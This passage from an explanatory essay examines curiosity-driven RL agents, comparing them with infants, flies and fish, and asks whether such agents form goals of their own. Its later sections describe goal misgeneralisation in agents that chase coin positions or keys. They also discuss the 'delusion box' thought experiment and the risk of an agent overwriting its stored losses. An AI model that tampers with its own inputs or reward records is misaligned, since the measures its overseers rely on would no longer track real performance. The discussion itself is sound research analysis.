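However, the experiment measured surprise, not learning. When a toy appears at random half the time, each event carries one bit, like the coin toss described earlier. That is close to the amount infants prefer, even when there is nothing left to learn. An infant who prefers moderate surprise would therefore keep watching, but one rewarded only for learning progress would not. Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants try to take in information at an intermediate rate, which differs slightly from trying to improve their predictions.

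### What infants do with objects that surprise them

Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration*, showed 110 infants aged 11 months either an event that broke the usual rules for objects, such as an object seeming to pass through a wall, or a nearly identical event that did not. The infants learned more effectively about objects that had broken the rules. Perez and Feigenson (2022) add that these infants mostly explored the object that had just surprised them, even though it was already familiar.

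How the infants explored depended on what they had seen. Stahl told Smithsonian Magazine that they banged a toy car that had seemed to pass through a wall, but picked up and dropped one that had seemed to roll over a gap without falling. She calls this hypothesis testing.

These results are consistent with both raw error and learning progress. The infants chose the object that had most defied their expectations, and a failed expectation shows where their predictions could improve. Learning progress may also explain why very surprising events held infants' interest here but not in the earlier experiment. Infants watching the screen could not find out why a toy was missing, whereas these infants could pick up the car and test it.

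Researchers could tell the two rewards apart by using an object that keeps behaving unpredictably, since only an infant seeking learning progress should eventually give up on it. Psychologists also disagree about what longer looking means in experiments like these. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* lists curiosity and a simple reaction to unusual visual features among the possible explanations.

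### A virtual infant with a caregiver

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023), Doyle, Shader and a team that again included Haber and Yamins gave a curious agent a more infant-like body and put it in a room with two balls and a scripted caregiver. The agent has two jointed arms and chooses among 13 actions, such as turning, moving forward or bending an elbow. It receives the positions and velocities of things in view instead of camera images.

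The caregiver watches until the agent "points", which means facing a ball or the caregiver and holding an arm straight out for five time steps. Pointing starts one of three games, in which the caregiver hides behind the agent, rolls a ball to it, or throws a ball around the room and chases it. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which each game began, averaged over three training runs.

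| Reward | Hiding | Rolling | Chasing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty (RND) | 15% | 53% | 23% | 91% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 38% | 35% | 14% | 87% |
| Prediction error | 7% | 64% | 2% | 73% |
| δ-Progress | 23% | 14% | 4% | 42% |
| None (random actions) | 30% | 9% | 0% | 39% |
| γ-Progress | 7% | 3% | 4% | 14% |

Social play thus emerged without any reward for it. The agents that sought novelty or disagreement started a game in about nine episodes out of ten, and their world-models were among the best at predicting what other agents had experienced. They only needed to discover that a certain pose made more happen in the room, so this doesn't show that they understood pointing as communication.

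The error-seeking agent usually started the rolling game, then spent most of it hitting the ball back and forth between its arms. Its world-model never learned to predict the ball well, so the reward stayed high. Doyle and colleagues treat this as a case of the white-noise problem and point out that people have ways of avoiding this kind of fixation, such as boredom.

The agents rewarded for learning progress did not take up social play. The γ-Progress agent started fewer games than one acting at random, even though evidence on infants' attention seems to favour this kind of reward.

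In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues trained agents with the disagreement reward and varied how often the caregiver responded to pointing, from 1% to 99% of episodes. Agents with an unresponsive caregiver concentrated on their own bodies. Those with a responsive caregiver encountered harder prediction problems involving the balls and the caregiver, and got better at them. An infant's shift from its own movements to the outside world may therefore depend partly on the people around it.

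The researchers have not compared the agent with real infants. They suggest doing so by recording how both move around matching rooms.

### Where adults look

Kim and colleagues compared their agents with people, though only in a small pilot. Twelve adults wore an eye tracker while watching plain robotic balls called Spheros, which moved in the same kinds of ways as the simulated spheres.

The adults quickly turned their attention to the animate balls. The γ-Progress agent spread its attention in a similar way, whereas the error-seeking agent had fixated on random movement in the simulated room. The γ-Progress reward therefore matched adult gaze well, even though it produced the least play in the virtual infant. Kim and colleagues consider the pilot too limited to show which model fits people best. Adults have also spent their lives watching people and animals, so they may look at lifelike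 movement out of habit rather than because they are learning from it.

### Zebrafish that stop trying

Young zebrafish swim to stay in place when the scenery seems to drift. If researchers hold a fish's head still, so that swimming no longer affects what it sees, the fish eventually stops swimming and later starts again. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* tests which intrinsic rewards make a simulated fish do the same.

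Simulated fish rewarded for prediction error, novelty, disagreement or γ-Progress ended up either swimming all the time or resting all the time. The researchers attribute this to rewards that fade as a behaviour becomes familiar. Their alternative, 3M-Progress, uses two world-models. The first learns in ordinary water and then stays fixed, while the second learns in the new situation. The reward is how far the mismatch between the two models' predictions rises above or falls below its recent average.

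Suppose the mismatch is 1 during swimming and 0 during rest. After a long swim the average is near 1, so resting gives a reward of about 1. After a long rest the average is near 0, so swimming also gives a reward of about 1. The agent is therefore always rewarded for switching, and it alternated between swimming and resting as real fish do. Its internal activity also matched recordings from the fishes' brains better than any other agent's did, and it accounted for nearly all of the variation a model could be expected to explain.

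The alternation is partly built in, because the researchers rewarded changes in both directions to encourage it. The brain recordings are a more independent test, but the fish were choosing between effort and rest, which is very different from choosing what to investigate.

### Fruit flies that turn left or right

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, compared 20 intrinsic rewards (seven for curiosity, three for entropy and ten for competency) with the behaviour of nine fruit flies. Each fly walked on a floating ball in the dark for 30 minutes with its head held still, and the flies made 3,786 turns in total. Activity in one brain region gave some indication of which way a fly would turn 8 to 15 seconds later.

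The researchers trained one agent for each reward in a detailed simulated fly body. Every tenth of a second, each agent chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. Each agent trained for 50 million choices in arenas with smells and obstacles. The researchers then stopped its learning and put it on a simulated ball, without sight or smell, for nine 30-minute runs.

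Researchers tried to predict the direction of each turn from the agent's internal activity 8 to 15 seconds earlier, and separately from its movement during the same period. Guessing at random would score 50%.

| | Left turns | Right turns | Predicted from internal activity | Predicted from movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
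| Never Give Up | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| γ-Progress | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| Prediction error in an inverse dynamics code | 0 | 14,997 | – | – |

The error-seeking agent turned only right, and the learning-progress agent turned left 97% of the time. Nine of the 20 agents either never turned or turned in only one direction.

The best overall match was DIAYN ("Diversity Is All You Need"), a competency method. At the start of each training episode, the agent receives one of 50 arbitrary labels, or skills. It earns more reward when another network can predict its skill from its sensations, so it learns to behave differently under each one. In each run on the ball, the agent kept a single skill. Some skills favoured left turns and others right, and this bias varied across skills about as much as it does across individual flies. As in the flies, internal activity predicted turns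 about 1.1 times as well as movement did.

Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly may follow a fairly fixed strategy, and that strategies differ from fly to fly. If so, the flies are quite unlike the 2018 agent, a single learner whose behaviour changes as its predictions improve.

This result is uncertain because the researchers trained each agent only once. Some of the flies' left or right bias may also come from how they were mounted on the ball, in which case DIAYN is partly matching an artifact of the experiment.

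Another weakness of the prediction scores is that they pool turns from all nine flies. One fly turned left 140 times and right only twice. A program given only the fly's identity, and always guessing that fly's more common direction, would score about 61%. Much of the 66.5% could therefore reflect differences between flies instead of a decision forming in advance. DIAYN's score has the same problem, because its network receives the skill as an input and each skill has its own bias.

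The 20 rewards did not include 3M-Progress, and the zebrafish researchers did not test DIAYN, so it is unclear whether one reward could fit both animals. Neither experiment gave the animals an object to approach.

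## Does the agent acquire goals of its own?

The curious agent learned to spend most of its time near an object, although nobody gave it that goal. There is good evidence that being near an object is one of the agent's goals in the loosest sense of the word, but little evidence that it is in stricter senses. Nobody has run the most telling experiment, which would leave the objects in place but remove the prediction error they cause.

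### Three senses of having a goal

An agent might be said to have a goal in any of these senses:

- It reliably brings about a certain state from many different starting points.
- It chooses its actions through an internal representation of that state.
- It keeps pursuing the state after doing so has stopped serving the reward.

These can come apart. A river reliably reaches the sea from almost anywhere without representing the sea.

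"Being near an object" does well on reliability as a candidate goal. The one-object experiment ran each of its 16 rooms for three time steps per update over 200,000 updates, which gave about 470 scenes in total, each with new random positions. The agent came to have an object in play in 61% of frames, compared with 0.4% for random actions. However, Haber and colleagues do not report in how many scenes the agent found the object. An agent that found it at once in six scenes out of ten, and never in the other four, would have a similar score. They also did not test the agent with an obstacle in its way.

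The evidence doesn't settle whether the agent represents a goal. A linear model could predict the object's position in the image from the agent's networks, so the networks encode where the object is. To represent a goal, they would also have to encode where the object should be, and that information would have to affect the agent's actions. The self-model outputs only forecasts of loss. Its inner layers might still represent a target, but nobody has tested this by altering the network's activity, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban player.

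### Is approaching objects only a means to high loss?

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else, as when people earn money to spend it. The design of the 2018 agent strongly suggests that being near objects is an instrumental goal, because the agent chooses its actions using a score that adds up only forecast losses. If the world-model learned to predict pushes as well as it predicts driving, the self-model would learn to forecast low loss near objects too. All 1,000 candidate actions would then score about the same, and the share of play should fall towards the 0.4% seen with random actions.

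The agent may have begun to lose interest in objects in the half-size room, where the world-model's loss dipped late in training. But the loss could have dipped because the world-model got better at predicting the results of pushes or because the agent was playing less, and Haber and colleagues do not discuss which. Average loss during play could also fall from 0.7 to 0.5 without changing the agent's incentives, since both values are above its single threshold of 0.28. The dip hints that objects were becoming more predictable, but it does not prove that the agent was losing interest in them.

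The interest might also never fade completely, because no network can work out some pushes, such as those that press an object into the floor. So even if an agent sought objects forever, that wouldn't show that its aim outlasts the reward, because the reward might still be there.

To find out whether the agent has acquired goals of its own, researchers would need to remove the reward. They would have to switch off pushing and set the correct answer for the six force and twist numbers to "middle class", as the program already does for objects out of reach. Bolting the objects down would increase the reward, because the images would show no trace of a push and the world-model would have to guess all the forces and twists.

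Whether the agent keeps approaching objects after they stop producing high loss may depend mostly on whether training continues. If it did, the agent should stop approaching them as the self-model learned that they no longer lead to high loss. The old losses would be gone from the buffers after about 83 updates, though the network's weights might take longer to adjust. If the researchers froze both networks beforehand, the forecasts could not adjust, and the agent would keep driving up to objects however little loss they produced.

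### Behaviours that appear and then vanish

Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, followed two curious agents for much longer. One was a simulated robot arm with a three-fingered gripper, which had a red cube and a blue cube in a bin with sloping sides. The other was a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joints. Each trained for 100,000 episodes, or 40 million time steps for the arm.

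The reward was the world-model's error in predicting the next state, compressed to between 0 and 1. A squared error of 0.1 gave a reward of 0.76 and one of 0.3 gave 0.995, so very large errors were rewarded little more than fairly large ones. The agents had no self-model. A standard learning algorithm trained their policies on stored experience labelled with rewards by the world-model.

Because the world-model kept improving, the most rewarding behaviour kept changing. Groth and colleagues describe one run for each robot:

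| Episodes so far | Robot arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First few thousand | Pushes both cubes around equally | Learns to balance |
| About 15,000 | Prefers the red cube and begins to lift it for sustained periods | Stumbles forwards and backwards |
| 25,000 to 30,000 | Lifts reliably without using the slopes | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| About 40,000 | Carries cubes out of the workspace and over long distances | Balances on one foot, catches itself when falling backwards, and learns to sit down |
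| About 55,000 | – | Returns to walking, now with quick turns and backward leaps |
| About 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Returns to balancing, with knee bends and stretches |
| About 80,000 | Starts moving both cubes at once | – |

The descriptions come mostly from watching the robots. For reaching, lifting and walking, the researchers also took measurements by saving a copy of the policy every 100 episodes and testing each copy 20 times.

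Lifting the red cube looked like a goal for a while. The arm did it steadily from about episode 20,000 to episode 35,000, then moved on to other things. We would expect this of an instrumental aim whose reward has shrunk. The arm's broader interest in the cubes lasted the whole run, but curiosity could also explain that, because there was always something about them that the arm had not yet learned to predict.

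The humanoid's balance was more durable because an episode ended early if the robot's hips tilted more than 15 degrees from upright. The reward was never negative, so a robot that fell after 50 of the 200 steps would lose the rewards from the other 150. Staying upright therefore gave the robot more time to earn curiosity rewards, whatever it was currently curious about.

Groth and colleagues consider it wasteful to lose these behaviours, because a robot that has learned to lift things should not have to learn it again. They preserved some of the behaviours by reusing the saved copies. They trained a new policy to lift the red cube for an ordinary task reward, and it could use five saved copies as fixed skills. They picked all five at random from the same period, which was either the first 10,000 episodes, the next 10,000, or the 10,000 after that.

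Copies from the two later periods sped up learning considerably. Over five training runs per condition, they helped about as much as a curriculum with extra hand-written rewards for reaching and moving the cube. The comparison appears to leave out the curiosity training itself, which took up to 30,000 episodes. That training would be easier to justify if the same copies helped with many tasks, but the experiment tested only one.

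A saved copy that lifts the cube will go on lifting it however predictable lifting becomes. It does so only because someone froze it.

### When a learned aim outlives its reward

An agent shows *goal misgeneralisation* when it competently pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one, an agent learned a platform game in which the only reward was a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

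Another of their games is closer to the curious agent's situation. The agent walks through a maze collecting keys, each of which opens one chest. It is rewarded only for opening chests, so keys are useful only for that. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed what it had already collected.

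The curious agent with frozen networks should fail in the same way, with objects in place of keys and prediction error in place of chests. Nobody has tested this. The main difference is that Langosco and colleagues tested agents that had stopped learning, while the 2018 agent normally keeps learning.

The pictures of keys also raise the question of what exactly the curious agent has learned to approach. All 16 shapes in the 2018 room had the same blue colour and texture, so the self-model could have learned that high loss follows "a large patch of blue in view" without learning anything about solid objects. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour affected its choice more than shape did. A blue poster on the wall and a red cone on the floor would test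 the curious agent in a similar way.

If the agent did go for the poster, a little variety in training might correct it. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a more systematic remedy, which is to train the agent to minimise its worst expected regret. Regret is the gap between the best score possible in a situation and the score the agent gets. Ordinary training improves the average score, which can stay high even if the agent does badly in rare situations. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible under approximate training of this sort, but not under training that minimises the worst expected regret. In grid worlds, existing methods based on regret were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy.

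The platform-game agent had one network for choosing actions and another, the critic, for estimating future reward. The critic gave the highest values to positions beside the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran straight through it on all 114 occasions. The two networks had therefore learned different objectives. This kind of misgeneralisation cannot occur in the 2018 agent, which has no separate network for choosing actions. Its behaviour cannot diverge from its forecasts in this way, although the forecasts can still be wrong.

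*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if an agent plans towards the wrong goal, a better model of the world may only make it pursue that goal more competently.

### Could a formal measure settle the question?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat having a goal as a matter of which description predicts behaviour better. A *device* follows a fixed rule from inputs to outputs. An *agent* acts, more or less competently, to achieve something. Their method calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under a weighted mixture of many devices, M_d, and under a mixture of agents with many possible goals, M_g. Starting from even odds, the probability that the system is an agent is

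M_g / (M_g + M_d).

A falling stone is easier to predict from physics than from a wish to reach the ground. Describing a Go-playing network as wanting to win is much shorter than listing its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room at 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions.

Langosco and colleagues used this measure to estimate the probability that policies in a small grid were agents. A policy that kept moving to where the goal had been during training, which was now the wrong place, scored 99.99%. One that had memorised a single path and got stuck elsewhere scored about 7%.

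To apply the measure to the curious agent, researchers would need a list of candidate goals, such as being near an object, facing a wall or staying in the middle of the room. They would also need a class of devices to compare these goals with, and would have to work out the best action for each goal in every situation. This is easy in a grid, but they would have to simplify the 2018 room a great deal to do it there. The result might still be close to the thermostat's, because a device that followed the three hand-written rules described earlier would predict much of what the agent does.

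In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score systems instead of sorting them into two categories. They assume the system is pursuing a certain goal with some degree of competence, and measure how much better this assumption predicts its actions than random guessing does. For a mouse that can go left or right and heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction under this assumption has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69.

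Their model of a goal-directed agent has the same form as the Boltzmann rule that the 2018 agent uses to choose actions. If we treat each choice as a single decision and the forecast loss as the goal, the model fits the agent perfectly. The goal-directedness score then depends heavily on β, which sets how random the agent's choices are. In the earlier example of turning towards an object or away from it, the score would be 0.004 with β = 0.1, 0.31 with β = 1 and 0.67 with β = 3, but we can learn little from these differences about what the agent is after.

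Measuring goal-directedness towards nearness would be more informative. It requires running other policies in the same environment, which a simulator makes possible, but there are some complications:

- A task that is easy to achieve by accident gives a lower score. Being near an object is therefore weaker evidence of a goal in the half-size room, where the agent's reach covers more of the floor.
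- An agent that perfectly avoided objects would score as high as one that perfectly sought them, unless researchers added a sign to the score.
- The score applies only to the situations in which researchers measure it, so it does not show whether the aim would survive a change in the room.

The measure also does not reliably distinguish a means from an end. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's decisions can affect a target only through an intermediate state, the system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate state as towards the target. In the 2018 room, driving and turning raise the loss almost entirely by bringing an object within reach. The agent's movements would therefore probably score at least as high for nearness as for prediction error, even if nearness were only a means to prediction error.

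Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and argue that choosing any of these descriptions involves assumptions. The same question applies to the curious agent, since "be near an object", "keep something blue in view" and "be where pushes work" all describe its behaviour equally well. Some of these descriptions would predict different behaviour in a room with a blue poster, so experiments can narrow the choice, though there will always be finer distinctions that remain untested.

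Rajcic and Søgaard also discuss two other approaches. One, by Everitt and colleagues, measures what a system can do and then how far it uses those abilities for a given task. This would help show whether the curious agent played inconsistently with some shapes because it couldn't keep hold of them or because it was less inclined to seek them. The other, by Xu and Rivera, trains a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from a network's internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that the classifier still has to distinguish a goal from a more specific version of it.

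### What if the agent could tamper with its own inputs?

An agent that wants high loss might have easier ways to get it than finding objects. In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, examined this with a thought experiment. Everything the agent observes passes through a "delusion box", which the agent can program to replace its observations with anything it likes. They considered idealised agents with unlimited computing power:

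- A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it programs the box to show the maximum reward at every step.
- A goal-seeking agent has to observe certain things to meet its goal, and programs the box to show them.
- A prediction-seeking agent wants to be right about what comes next, and programs the box to show something simple.
- A knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many theories of its environment as possible, and does not keep using the box.

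The reward-seeking agent will use the box without being certain that it exists, as long as its confidence exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), where *r* is the average reward it expects without the box. If *r* is 0.5, it needs to be about 67% sure.

The knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently because it gains nothing from observations it has written itself. Only observations from the real environment can rule out theories about the world outside the box, because the agent already knows what the program will produce.

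The curious agent of 2018 seeks prediction error, which is not quite the same as knowledge. Ring and Orseau briefly consider an agent of this kind, which earns a reward of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction, and state that it cannot use the box to maximise its reward either. This makes sense for an ideal predictor, which can work out the output of any program it writes.

A few lines of code can produce a stream of numbers that looks random, and a real network trained as a world-model would keep failing to predict it. An error-seeking agent with such a limited world-model would therefore have an incentive to fill its own view with static.

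The argument fails even for an ideal predictor when the environment contains real randomness. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) point out in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that an agent that seeks improbable observations behaves like a knowledge-seeker in a deterministic environment, but may not when chance is involved. In *AIXIjs* (2017), two such agents that started next to a source of random observations in a grid world stopped exploring and watched it constantly, while an agent rewarded for information gain explored normally.

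In MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau acknowledged that the knowledge-seeking agent of 2011 works only in deterministic environments, might stare at television static forever, and could be described as deluding itself. *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) replaced that agent's reward with information gain and showed that the new agent does not treat noise as information.

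The 2018 agent could not tamper with anything, but its design suggests that the latent-prediction agent would gain from scrambling its camera image, while the main agent would probably gain little, for the same reasons as with the wall of static discussed earlier.

Both agents would also be vulnerable to tampering with their stored losses. The self-model learns from losses that the program stores in the buffer. If some action could overwrite them with larger numbers, the self-model would learn to predict high values for that action, and the agent would come to prefer it. In this respect, the 2018 agent resembles the reward-seeker more than the knowledge-seeker, because it acts to raise a recorded number. That number tracks real surprises only because nothing in the room can overwrite it.

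### Whose aim is it?

The 2018 experiment can be read as showing that a simple drive can give rise to aims that nobody rewarded. The robot arm of Groth and colleagues is a better example than the 2018 agent, because it is unlikely that anyone would have predicted it would balance cubes on their corners.

The opposite reading is that the designers had already set the agent's goal when they chose the error signal and the environment, as the tuned loss threshold in the 2018 room suggests. This reading applies to the robot arm too, because 48 of the 72 numbers its world-model had to predict described the cubes, although 16 of those 48, such as the cubes' dimensions, never changed.

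Both readings are partly right. The designers' choices largely determined that objects would be worth seeking, but did much less to determine what the agent would do with an object once it had one. The surprising part of the robot arm's behaviour was what it did with objects once it had them.

But an aim can be an agent's own even if it came from something else. Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to people, who were selected for passing on their genes but tend to care more about things like food and love. People still care about these things when doing so doesn't help pass on their genes, which is a good reason to call the aims their own. On present evidence, the curious agent would lose interest in objects once they stopped producing prediction errors, unless someone had switched off its learning.
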